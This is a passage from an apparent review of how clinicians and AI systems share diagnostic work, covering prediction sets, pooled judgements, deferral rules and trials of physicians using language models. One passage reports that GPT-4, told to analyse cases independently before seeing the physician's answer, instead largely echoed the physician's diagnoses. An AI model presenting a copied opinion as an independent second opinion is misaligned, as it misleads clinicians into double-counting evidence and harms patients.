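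The guarantee holds only on average, so coverage can be much lower on difficult cases. Suppose the sets include the true diagnosis in 98 per cent of 700 easy cases and 71 per cent of 300 hard ones. Overall coverage is still about 90 per cent, but around 87 of the 101 missed diagnoses are in hard cases, where the clinician most needs help.

A clinician who must choose from the set will always be wrong when the true diagnosis is not in it. Accuracy under this rule equals the set's coverage multiplied by the clinician's accuracy when the true diagnosis is in the set. If a clinician working alone is right 75 per cent of the time, a set with 90 per cent coverage therefore helps only if the clinician is right for more than 83 per cent of the patients whose true diagnosis is in the set.

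The hospital could instead let clinicians choose a diagnosis outside the list. A clinician who knows that the patient fell last week could then diagnose a fracture that the list omits. But clinicians could also reject lists that contain the right diagnosis, so this option improves accuracy only if they correct more errors than they introduce.

With only two possible answers, a strict prediction set amounts to routing, because a one-item list gives an answer and a two-item list indicates only that the program is uncertain. A shortlist offers a different kind of help only when several diagnoses are plausible. It may shorten the clinician's search, but the clinician still handles every case unless one-item lists are entered in the record without review.

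### Pooling independent judgements

In the radiology experiment, people were bad at combining the program's probability with their own. A formula can do this if the clinician and the program judge the case separately and neither sees the other's answer. A simple version adds up the evidence on the log-odds scale:

log O = log O₀ + w₁ · log(O₁ / O₀) + w₂ · log(O₂ / O₀)

O₀ is the odds of disease before anyone has examined the image, O₁ the clinician's odds, O₂ the machine's odds and O the pooled odds. The weights w₁ and w₂ determine how much each judgement counts.

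If the two judgements are well calibrated and rest on separate evidence, both weights should be 1. If they share evidence, the weights should be lower. In the earlier example of double counting, 20 per cent of patients had pneumonia, and the radiologist and the program each arrived at 50 per cent from the same shadow. Weights of 1 would repeat the radiologist's error and give 80 per cent. Weights of one half give 50 per cent, which is right when the evidence is identical. If the evidence overlaps only partly, weights of 0.7, for example, would give about 64 per cent.

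A hospital can estimate the weights by logistic regression on past cases for which it has both judgements and the true answer. The benefit depends on the task. A similar fitted formula improved on the program alone in Agarwal and colleagues' radiology experiment but added very little in their fact-checking experiment.

With pooling, the final judgement comes from a formula. Suppose the radiologist estimates the probability of pneumonia at 30 per cent and the program's output is 70 per cent, with weights of 0.5 and 0.7 and the same 20 per cent starting point. The pooled probability is 61 per cent. If the hospital treats everyone above 50 per cent, it will treat this patient even though the radiologist thought pneumonia unlikely. The people who chose the weights and the treatment threshold had more influence on the decision than the radiologist who read the image.

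The hospital could show the radiologist the pooled result and let them make the final decision. This makes it an assisted decision again, and the radiologist may count their own opinion twice. The pooled figure of 61 per cent already includes that opinion, so adjusting it towards their own estimate of 30 per cent would count it again.

A formula can also make use of a clinician who is consistently wrong. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, study predictions of a number, such as the size of a tumour. Their final prediction is

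m + Δ(m − h)

where m is the expert's answer, h is the program's, and Δ is a correction that depends on how far apart they are. If a radiologist measures every tumour 2 mm too large, Δ only has to subtract 2 mm. Ordinary routing would judge the radiologist on the uncorrected measurements and might stop asking. Even a system with a correction may stop too early, because the radiologist seems less useful than they are while the system is still learning Δ. The method allows for this when it decides whom to ask. On four data streams, its total cost, including fees for the experts, was lower than that of seven methods that used the experts' answers unchanged.

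The method's mathematical guarantee assumes that the best correction follows a fixed rule. A radiologist who discovers that the system subtracts 2 mm and starts adding 2 mm to compensate would violate this assumption. Agarwal and colleagues raised the same difficulty about radiologists who know that a formula will adjust their answers. The method also needs the true outcome after every case, which is as hard to obtain here as it is for Modiste.

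Pooling takes as much of the clinician's time as reading every image alone, unless the system requests the clinician's input only on some cases. In the design by Pugnana and colleagues, the hospital sets a budget for these requests, for example 30 per cent of cases. The system estimates how much the clinician's input would reduce the expected loss on each case and requests it where the reduction is largest. A second model then decides those cases using what the clinician supplies, which might be a diagnosis, a degree of confidence, the result of an extra test or a whole report. The first model decides the rest. Pugnana and colleagues report that this design outperforms learning to defer when the clinician supplies more than a bare prediction. It saves time and uses information that only the clinician has, but it is the furthest of these designs from what Banerjee and colleagues want, because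 a model makes every decision.

### Questioning the model

MedSyn (2025) is a dialogue system in which the physician questions the model. These questions could in principle help the physician avoid counting the same evidence twice. A radiologist could ask what supports the answer "pneumonia", learn that it is the shadow they had already noticed, and give the answer little extra weight.

This works only if the model's explanation is faithful, and a language model can offer a plausible reason that had no part in producing its answer. The doctor's questions may also influence the replies. If a doctor who suspects heart failure asks "Could this be heart failure?" and receives arguments for it, the doctor may mistake their own suspicion for independent support. Asking for the model's view before mentioning the suspicion would reduce this risk, but the doctor may then anchor on the model's answer.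 Recording a private judgement before the conversation starts avoids both problems, but adds time to a design that already takes longer than the others.

### The designs compared

These designs save time mostly by letting a machine close cases without a clinician, so those that save the most time are also the closest to routing.

| Design | Who sees what | Order | Who decides | Is clinician time saved? |
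|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided deferral | Clinician sees the machine's reading and reasons on deferred cases | Machine, then clinician | Machine on the cases it keeps, clinician on the rest | Yes, on the cases the machine keeps |
| Human first, selective advice | Machine receives the clinician's first answer; clinician sees the machine's only when it is likely to help | Clinician, machine, clinician | Clinician | No |
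| Personalised support | Clinician sees whichever support the tool selects, or none | Machine, then clinician | Clinician | No |
| Prediction set | Clinician sees a shortlist of diagnoses | Machine, then clinician | Clinician, but only within the list under a strict rule | Little, unless one-item lists bypass the clinician |
| Pooling | Neither sees the other's answer; the formula receives both | Either order, independently | Formula | Only if the system consults the clinician on some cases and not others |
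| Dialogue | Each receives the other's questions and replies | Back and forth | Clinician | No, it probably takes longer |

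## What clinicians do with a machine's advice

Any design that shows a clinician a machine's output depends on how the clinician uses it. If clinicians follow the machine mostly when it is right, the two together will do better than either alone. If clinicians can't tell when it is right, a hospital may do better to let either the clinician or the machine decide alone. Testing this requires comparing assisted clinicians with both unaided clinicians and the machine alone. In recent experiments with language models, assisted physicians usually did better than unaided ones, but they did not do better than the model alone.

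### Physicians with language models

In a trial that later researchers set out to improve on, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), fifty physicians diagnosed written cases using their usual references, with or without GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023. The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review, gives the adjusted difference between the two groups of physicians as 2 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −4 to 8.

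Physicians gained more when the task was to choose treatments and next steps. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians worked through five cases, and those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it but took about two minutes longer per case. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on machine second opinions, having a physician involved did not automatically improve on GPT-4 alone.

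One explanation for the disappointing diagnostic result was that physicians did not know how to question the model. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, therefore gave GPT-4 detailed instructions for working with a clinician. Their system analyses the case, compares its diagnoses with the physician's, points out disagreements and criticises both. Seventy physicians used it on the same cases as in the earlier trial. The group that saw the system's analysis before answering averaged 85 per cent, and the group that answered first and could revise after seeing the analysis averaged 82 per cent.

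The unaided score of 75 per cent comes from the first answers of the group that saw the AI's analysis later, according to the preprint *From Tool to Teammate* (2025). Comparing this score with that of the physicians who saw the analysis first is therefore a comparison between randomly formed groups. The group that saw it later is compared with its own first answers, so part of its 7-point gain may come from looking at the case twice.

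*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 101 radiologists in the United States were asked to diagnose 20 published cases, each with a short description and a CT or MRI scan. A control group worked without a model. The other radiologists saw GPT-4's output in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with brief justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Only the step-by-step reasoning clearly raised accuracy.

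In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied 46 physicians who treat skin disease. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After each answer, the physician saw the option chosen by CORA, a language-model system that searches guidelines and a textbook, along with the passages it cited, and could then revise. This experiment had no separate control group.

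| Experiment | Clinician alone | Clinician with advice | Machine alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 85% (AI first), 82% (clinician first) | 87% |
| Spitzer and colleagues | Control group | Above control by 5.0 points (diagnosis), 2.5 (list) or 12.2 (reasoning) | Above every group |
| Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

The 87.5 per cent figure for CORA is calculated from the counts published by Chanda and colleagues. In the experiment by Everett and colleagues, the gap between the assisted physicians and the machine could be due to chance. Still, none of the four studies shows complementarity.

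Written cases favour the machine, however, because someone has already examined the patient, chosen the relevant facts and typed them out, so the model receives everything the physician does. A physician in a clinic has to find those facts, and may know things that never reach the record. The machine-alone scores are therefore weak evidence of how a program would do if nobody had prepared the case for it.

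Earlier experiments, in medicine and other fields, had produced a similar pattern. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Combinations tended to beat that better performer when it was the person, and to fall short of it when it was the AI. This may be because people who are good at a task are also good at judging when a machine has got it wrong. If so, AI assistance would become harder to justify as the AI improves.

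There are still too few medical studies of language models for a similar estimate. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found ten eligible studies published by June 2025, but they could include only two in their pooled score for diagnosis and management. Assistance raised that score by 4.9 points, but the prediction interval, the range in which a new study's result would probably fall, runs from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41.

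### Refusing right answers and accepting wrong ones

Chanda and colleagues publish enough detail to show where assisted physicians did worse than CORA. Working alone, the 46 physicians were right on 521 of 736 decisions. CORA was right on another 171 that they had got wrong, so physicians who always knew whether to trust their own judgement or CORA's would have been right on 692, or 94 per cent, well above CORA's own 87.5 per cent. That would have been clear complementarity, but the assisted physicians achieved only about half of the possible gain.

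They lost most of the rest by refusing good advice. The physicians still ended with a wrong answer in 61 of the 171 cases in which CORA could have corrected them. In the 48 cases in which they were right and CORA was wrong, they gave up the right answer 17 times. They also abandoned six right answers that CORA had agreed with. They therefore lost more than three times as many answers to automation neglect as to over-reliance.

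The physicians were, however, about equally prone to neglect and over-reliance. They failed to follow right advice 36 per cent of the time and followed wrong advice 35 per cent of the time. Neglect did more damage because CORA was right far more often than it was wrong. This may explain part of the disagreement between Banerjee and colleagues, who fear over-reliance, and Agarwal and colleagues, who found that radiologists gave predictions too little weight. The same clinician can make both errors, and the machine's accuracy determines which does more damage.

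In these counts, seeing CORA's answer increased the number of right answers by about 16 per 100 decisions when CORA was right and reduced it by about 18 when CORA was wrong. If physicians responded in the same way to a weaker system, its advice would help on average as long as it was right more than about 53 per cent of the time. The 44 per cent limit on giving way in the invented X-ray example also depends on the accuracy assumed for the machine.

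CORA also tended to make mistakes on questions that people found hard. Physicians working alone were right on 73 per cent of the decisions where CORA was right, but on only 52 per cent of those where it was wrong, so they were less likely to know the right answer when they needed to overrule it.

These figures come from multiple-choice questions and from a version of CORA built on Llama 4 Scout, a model a clinic could run on its own computers. When built on GPT-5 instead, CORA answered 93 per cent of the team's benchmark questions correctly. A physician who refused a third of that version's good advice would score further below it.

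### Errors planted in the advice

Researchers get few chances to see how people handle a machine's mistakes when the machine is seldom wrong, so some plant errors. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for such a trial in Pakistan, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the result. Forty-four physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

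Physicians given clean advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3. The difference was 14 points after adjustment. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases in the first group and 76.1 per cent in the second. If the errors did not affect the second group's three clean cases, those physicians must have been right on roughly 60 per cent of the flawed ones, so they often resisted the bad advice. But they may also have become suspicious of the good advice, in which case some of the lost accuracy came from ignoring it.

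The trial had no unaided group, so it cannot show whether flawed advice was worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong advice lowered accuracy significantly below the unaided level.

Even comparing with an unaided group doesn't show how often advice causes errors, because a physician who gives the same wrong diagnosis as the machine might have made that mistake without it. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, found a good way to separate errors caused by the advice from those that would have happened anyway. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An assistant listened to every consultation and generated diagnoses, but the doctors saw them in only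 some of the consultations, chosen at random.

When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8 per cent of consultations if they could see the suggestion and in 38.8 per cent if it was hidden. Most of the agreement therefore came from coincidence or from the same symptoms misleading both doctor and assistant. The difference of 17 percentage points is the best estimate of the suggestion's influence, but it was not statistically significant with so few doctors.

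With the AI assistant, one of the doctor's three diagnoses was right in 74.6 per cent of consultations, compared with 62.3 per cent without it. Doctors in the unaided consultations could not look anything up, so the gain would probably be smaller in practice. The paper's affiliations include Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

The best-known evidence for automation bias in imaging is older. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested score on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed that the suggestions came from a new AI product. All of the first ten were right, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, gives the results by experience:

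| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

On the last 40 mammograms the suggestions were right 70 per cent of the time. At the rates in the table, inexperienced readers would have been right on about 62 per cent of them and very experienced readers on about 71 per cent. The inexperienced readers would have done better to copy every suggestion, because they followed most of the wrong ones and rejected a fifth of the right ones. Accuracy fell sharply when suggestions were wrong, but ten right answers in a row had given the readers some reason to trust the source. Collins' objection to calling justified trust a bias applies here too.

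Planted errors also differ from the errors a model makes on its own. If a trial's designer picks a plausible wrong diagnosis for half the cases, the resulting system is persuasive but very unreliable, and few hospitals would buy it. These trials measure how vulnerable physicians are to a convincing mistake, but the harm in practice also depends on how often such mistakes occur.

### Reasons, citations and guidance

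In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, the form of the advice changed how radiologists responded to it. The table shows how often their diagnosis matched GPT-4's. The ranges cover cases with both right and wrong explanations. For the list, only the top diagnosis counts as a match.

| Form of advice | Agreement when GPT-4 was right | Agreement when GPT-4 was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 81–90% | 25–31% |
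| Ranked list of five | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians notice the model's errors. The figures fit that conclusion when reasoning is compared with the list, but not when it is compared with the bare diagnosis, because radiologists in those two groups agreed with wrong answers about equally often. Reasoning seems to have helped mainly by making radiologists more likely to accept right answers. GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step (80 per cent of cases) than when it gave only a diagnosis (75 per cent).

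The researchers tried to remove that advantage in two ways. After they adjusted statistically for whether the output was correct, the reasoning was still ahead of the other formats. When they kept only the cases in which all the formats were right or all were wrong, it was no longer ahead, and radiologists scored 94 per cent with reasoning and 96 with the list. GPT-4 was wrong on only four to seven of the 20 cases in each format, so even the striking result for the list could depend on a few unusual patients.

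That result still matters for prediction sets, which also give the clinician a shortlist. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses creates an illusion of completeness, so that radiologists stop looking for a sixth. Unlike GPT-4's list, a conformal prediction set has a known chance of containing the true diagnosis, but a clinician might treat the two the same way.

Citations similarly made CORA's users more likely to accept both right and wrong advice. Physicians rated whether each cited passage supported CORA's answer. When they thought at least one did, they accepted correct advice that contradicted their own answer 77 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent when they thought none did. But they also gave up a correct answer for CORA's wrong one in 15 of 23 cases when they thought at least one passage supported it, compared with 2 of 25 when they thought none did.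 A passage about the right disease can seem to support an answer without establishing it.

Chanda and colleagues did not vary the citations at random, and the physicians rated the cited passages after seeing CORA's answer. Physicians who were already convinced by the answer may therefore have rated the passages more generously. An experiment that attached good and bad citations to the same answers would show whether citation quality affects how convincing physicians find an answer.

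These findings bear only indirectly on the proposal by Banerjee and colleagues to give clinicians guidance but no decision. In all the experiments with physicians described above, the advice could include a diagnosis, a recommendation or a chosen answer. Spitzer and colleagues measured the effect of adding reasons to a verdict, not the effect of reasons alone. The assistant in the Spanish consultations also suggested questions to ask and examinations to perform. These suggestions are guidance in the strict sense, but the doctors saw them alongside a list of likely diagnoses, so nobody can tell which of the two helped.

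The results weaken the idea that withholding the verdict is enough to prevent over-reliance. *AI Consilium* mentions a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians agree more with diagnoses, even though the explanations contained errors. Chanda and colleagues cite an imaging study in which heatmaps, which colour the parts of a scan that influenced a program's diagnosis, led radiologists to defer faster to the diagnosis whether it was right or wrong. A direct test would give some clinicians only a description of the findings and others the same description followed by a diagnosis, with errors in some of the descriptions.

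### Who should answer first

Many designers want the clinician to answer before seeing the AI's analysis, to prevent anchoring. The trial by Everett and colleagues gives this idea little support. Physicians who saw the analysis first scored 3 points higher overall than those who answered first, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, they scored a statistically significant 8.9 points higher. If the AI is better than the physician, as it was here, being drawn towards its answer usually helps. If errors were planted in the AI's analysis, answering first might well be better.

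The trial also revealed an unintended anchoring effect. Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the system together with the case. The model was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering the physician's view, but it apparently did not. In 48 per cent of a sample of these cases, the model's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses. The figure was 3 per cent when researchers compared similar physician answers with lists the model had written without seeing them.

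A physician in that position gets a second opinion that partly copies the first. Agreement is then weak evidence that the diagnosis is right, and a physician who takes it as confirmation makes the double-counting error that Agarwal and colleagues found in radiologists. The simple remedy is to send the model the case alone, store its answer, and only then show it the physician's diagnosis.

### Advice during live care

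Two studies took place in working clinics, where nobody prepared a written case for the AI beforehand. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 clinics run by Penda Health, a Kenyan provider. Physicians who reviewed the visits found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had an AI tool. That is one fewer diagnostic error in about every 18 visits. It implies that about a third of the visits without the tool had a diagnostic error, so even imperfect advice had many chances to help.

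When GPT-4.1 reviewed the visits instead, the measured reduction in diagnostic errors was larger, at 19 per cent, so studies that use one language model to judge the benefits of another should be read with caution. The study compares clinicians with and without the tool, so it does not show how the tool would have performed alone. Performance alone would be hard even to define in a primary care clinic, since somebody has to talk to the patient and examine them.

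*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial of PreA, a chatbot whose assessments could reach the doctor before a consultation. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had PreA's assessments from those of doctors who did not, and their diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This suggests that doctors did not simply copy the assessments, but it also means that PreA did not detectably improve those decisions.

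### Differences between clinicians

The average effect of AI advice can hide the fact that some clinicians do worse with it. In a follow-up to the radiology experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, Yu and colleagues (2024) studied 140 radiologists on 15 chest X-ray tasks and found that the effect of AI assistance varied widely among them. Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict who would benefit, and weaker radiologists did not consistently gain more than stronger ones.

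In the mammography study, experienced readers resisted wrong suggestions much better. This may be compatible with what Yu and colleagues found, because they measured the overall effect, while Dratsch and colleagues analyzed the cases with wrong suggestions separately. An experienced radiologist may reject more of the machine's errors but also more of its good advice, and end up no better off.

If seniority doesn't identify the people who use advice well, a hospital can't simply give the program to trainees and withhold it from consultants. It would have to measure each clinician's performance with and without advice, roughly as Modiste does for its users, and that takes many cases. Of CORA's 46 users, 37 improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse, but each answered only 16 questions, too few to show which physicians would benefit in the long run.

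Rajpurkar has suggested using the clinician's own uncertainty instead. According to the conference report *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, he proposed that the AI handle the cases it is confident about and that clinicians read the rest, seeing the AI's output only when they are unsure. This suits clinicians who know when to doubt their own readings, but it doesn't help those who are confident and wrong, as the fact-checkers in the later experiment by Agarwal and colleagues often were.

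### Training people to use advice

One possible remedy is onboarding, a short course on a machine's strengths and weaknesses that people take before they start working with it. Mozannar and colleagues (2023) developed a way to create this course automatically. Their method searches past cases for groups where people rely on the AI too little or too much. A language model then describes each group in words, and people practise on examples from it. Onboarding raised the human-AI team's accuracy by 5.2 per cent at spotting traffic lights in pictures of roads, but had no effect on its accuracy at answering multiple-choice questions.

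People may find it easier to recognise the kind of picture a model tends to get wrong, such as a dark or blurred one, than the kind of question. If so, onboarding might work better for X-rays than for written diagnoses. The radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues studied 50 examples with the AI's output before they started and still misused its predictions, but those examples came without an explanation of where the AI was weak, so they are not a fair test of onboarding.

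In medicine, the most encouraging figures come from a trial with 58 physicians, run by researchers at LUMS, a university in Pakistan. All the physicians took 20 hours of training, which included how to recognise an AI's mistakes. Those who could then use GPT-4o scored 71 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, while those with conventional online resources scored 43 per cent. This 28-point gain is far larger than the 2-point gain in the trial by Goh and colleagues, whose physicians had no such training.

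The training may not explain the whole difference. The Pakistani physicians' unaided score was much lower than the 74 per cent in the American trial, which left more room for improvement, and the model was newer. Everyone took the course, so the trial cannot show how untrained physicians would have done. The physicians in the planted-error trial had also completed a 20-hour course, and flawed advice still lowered their scores by 14 points. Training may make physicians more ready to use a model without making them much better at spotting its errors. To test this, researchers would have to randomly assign physicians to training or no training and give both groups a mixture of right and wrong advice.

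Warnings at the moment of decision have worked better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 trained physicians saw six recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half, with an interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

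The ratings came from three other language models, so the warnings added information as well as a reminder to be careful. These models would probably flag an error that a researcher had inserted, but they might miss one that ChatGPT made itself, because models trained on similar text can share the same gaps. The warnings could therefore help less with natural errors.

*Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026) tested reminders about responsibility. Ninety-six physicians in China diagnosed ten written cases, then saw GPT-5.2's diagnosis and its reasons. The physicians could revise their own diagnosis when it differed from GPT-5.2's.

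| What physicians read about responsibility | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.2% |
| The physician bears all of it | 59.6% |
| Physician and developer share it equally | 49.6% |
| Reminders tied to disagreements with the AI | 71.7% |

Telling physicians that they were fully responsible did not improve their accuracy, but reminders that appeared when they disagreed with the AI raised it by 12.5 points. The equal-responsibility group had the lowest accuracy, though this could be chance, since each group had only 24 members. Both this group and the group that received reminders at disagreements agreed with the AI and revised their diagnoses more often than the control group. Because the reminder group had the highest accuracy, the reminders seem to have improved which diagnoses physicians changed, as well as increasing how many they changed. Liu and Wu caution that alert fatigue could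 erode the effect over time, and ten cases in one sitting are too few to test this.

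## What happens to the cases left to one agent

Clinicians cannot misuse advice they never receive, which is one attraction of separating responsibilities. But predictions of how well separation will work usually assume that a clinician does equally well on a case whatever other cases the rule sends them. In the system loss, the clinician's answer hᵢ comes from past records, often from a time when clinicians read everything. If the answer also depends on the whole set D of deferred cases, and on the message m that accompanies them, the clinician's loss on a deferred case is

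ℓ(yᵢ, hᵢ(D, m))

Changing the routing rule changes D, so it may also change the answers that made the rule look good.

In the invented example of 1,000 X-rays, the clinician is 5 percentage points more accurate than the machine on the hard images. If reading nothing but hard images lowered the clinician's accuracy by that much, routing would lose its advantage over the machine alone. Experiments have found changes in accuracy of roughly this size, though not always in the same direction.

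### What people do when told that the machine has deferred

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 online participants whether photographs from wildlife cameras in the Serengeti showed an animal. Each participant judged 80 photographs that a program had deferred. The researchers chose the photographs so that the program's answer was right for half of them, and varied the message that came with each one. The last two figures below are calculated from averages in the paper.

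| Message | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The program deferred | 61.9% |
| The program's prediction | about 56% |
| Both | about 59% |

People did better when they knew that the program had deferred, and worse when they saw its prediction. Compared with no message, seeing the prediction alone raised accuracy by 5.1 points on photographs the program got right and lowered it by 8.7 points on those it got wrong. People already agreed with about 70 per cent of the correct predictions without seeing them, so showing those predictions had less room to improve accuracy. Guided deferral may carry the same risk, because it shows clinicians the same kind of prediction, although with reasons attached.

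Bondi and colleagues suggest that when people knew the program had deferred, they expected a difficult photograph and concentrated harder. This is a guess, because the study did not measure how long people took. Participants also saw the deferral message on only half of their photographs. In a routing system, clinicians would see it on every case on their list, so it may soon lose its effect.

Clinicians reacted differently in a medical experiment. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure, a severe breathing problem that can have several causes at once. For each patient, they decided whether to treat pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They handled three cases without AI and then six with it. One group saw all the AI's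 predictions. For the other group, the researchers withheld every wrong prediction, along with a few right ones, and showed the message "the model defers to you" instead.

The results below cover only the conditions for which the researchers withheld a prediction, or would have done so:

| What clinicians saw | Right decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
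| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The AI's predictions, mostly wrong | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the AI deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Deferral prevented the extra unneeded treatments that wrong predictions caused, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than they had without AI. This increase was statistically significant, although the difference in overall accuracy between deferral and no AI could be due to chance. The increase matters because, as Jabbour and colleagues point out, undertreating acute respiratory failure may do more harm than overtreating it.

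The clinicians may have taken the AI's silence about a condition as a sign that the patient did not have it. They had all ticked a box to confirm that deferral did not mean this, but they may have done so without taking it in. The conditions with visible predictions may also have come to mind more easily. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among the 181 clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in practice and by only 2 among the 78 who had. Experience with these tools might therefore solve the problem, although the experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians.

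The cases without AI always came first, and missed treatments rose by about the same amount in both groups afterwards, so tiredness, haste or something else that changed during the survey might explain part of the increase. The clinicians also saw predictions about the patient's other conditions, so the experiment is better evidence about dividing one patient's findings between clinician and AI than about sending whole patients to one or the other.

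### A list made only of deferred cases

Besides the effect of a deferral message on what clinicians know about a case, routing changes which cases they see and how difficult those cases are. Individual volunteers who had labelled the Serengeti photographs in the past were right about 96 per cent of the time on the mix of photographs used to design the routing rule. Participants in the experiment were right on 58 per cent of the deferred photographs when they saw no message. The comparison is rough, because the two groups were different people and the researchers had picked photographs that the program often got wrong. Still, a person's accuracy on ordinary work can be a very poor guide to their accuracy on deferred cases.

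Difficult cases also take longer. Bondi and colleagues allow one second for an easy photograph and five to ten for a hard one. If a hard image takes twice as long as an easy one, the 300 deferred images in the X-ray example take about 22 hours to read instead of 14. Agarwal and colleagues' reading times suggest a smaller difference for real chest X-rays.

Routing can also change how common a disease is on the clinician's list. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested three routing methods on the task of detecting a pneumothorax in chest X-rays. Of the training images, 3.2 per cent showed one. When the methods deferred about a tenth of all images, they deferred between 38 and 48 per cent of those with a pneumothorax. A program has few training examples of a rare condition, so it tends to be less sure about it.

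Suppose a hospital has the same proportion of pneumothoraces and the rule works equally well there. Of 1,000 images, about 32 show a pneumothorax, and the rule defers 100 to the clinician. Those 100 include 12 to 16 of the 32, so the condition is four or five times as common among them as among all 1,000 images. The machine labels the other 16 to 20, and nobody checks whether those labels are correct.

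Pesenti and colleagues then tested whether an unbalanced list affects the person who works through it. They recruited 300 members of the public and excluded those who had switched browser tabs more than once, which left 226. Each person sorted 150 images of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. All the images came from a set that a routing method had deferred. Smooth galaxies made up 90 per cent of the images for one group, 50 per cent for another and 10 per cent for a third. Everyone received the same instructions, and nobody learned during the task whether their answers were right.

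People did worst on whichever kind of galaxy was most common on their list. They classified smooth galaxies correctly 62 per cent of the time when most of the list was smooth, 72 per cent when half was, and 79 per cent when little of it was. The pattern appears similar for non-smooth galaxies, judging by the overall averages, with about 65 per cent classified correctly when most of the list was non-smooth and 78 per cent when the list was balanced. Because most images on the unbalanced lists were of the kind people judged badly, the groups given those lists scored about 10 points lower overall than the group given a balanced list.

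The group whose list was 90 per cent smooth answered "smooth" only about 57 per cent of the time. They seem to have expected a more even mix and doubted their own judgement when the same answer kept coming up. Psychologists call this the test-taker's effect, after students who change a correct answer because they have already chosen "B" several times in a row.

As evidence, Pesenti and colleagues show that when people with unbalanced lists switched answers, they were more likely to be wrong after a long run of the same answer. However, this could happen even if people judged every galaxy independently. A long run usually consists of the common answer, so people end it by switching to the rare answer, which is usually wrong on such a list. After a short run, they more often switch back to the common answer, which is usually right. The drop in accuracy on unbalanced lists is therefore better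 established than the explanation for it.

The result is also the opposite of the prevalence effect, the tendency to miss more targets when targets are rare, which researchers have found in airport security and breast screening. A deferred list with more disease than usual should reduce such misses. The test-taker's effect would instead cause false alarms among the healthy images that still make up most of the list. Neither effect predicts the missed treatments that Jabbour and colleagues found, so a hospital cannot assume that clinicians' errors will shift in a particular direction. Radiologists who know roughly how common a disease is on their list may also be harder to mislead than members of the public sorting galaxies. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling people that deferred cases may be unevenly distributed, which would take almost no effort.

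There is less evidence about fatigue. Accuracy did not change across the three sets of 50 galaxies, but the researchers had kept the task short to avoid tiring people. The clinicians who assessed respiratory cases had only nine, though they rated them as slightly harder when the AI deferred. But Pesenti and colleagues mention an experiment by Hemmer and colleagues in which people felt more capable and more satisfied with cases an AI had delegated than with randomly chosen ones. These studies don't show how a radiologist would perform after a full day of difficult images with no easy ones in between.

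### Loss of skill

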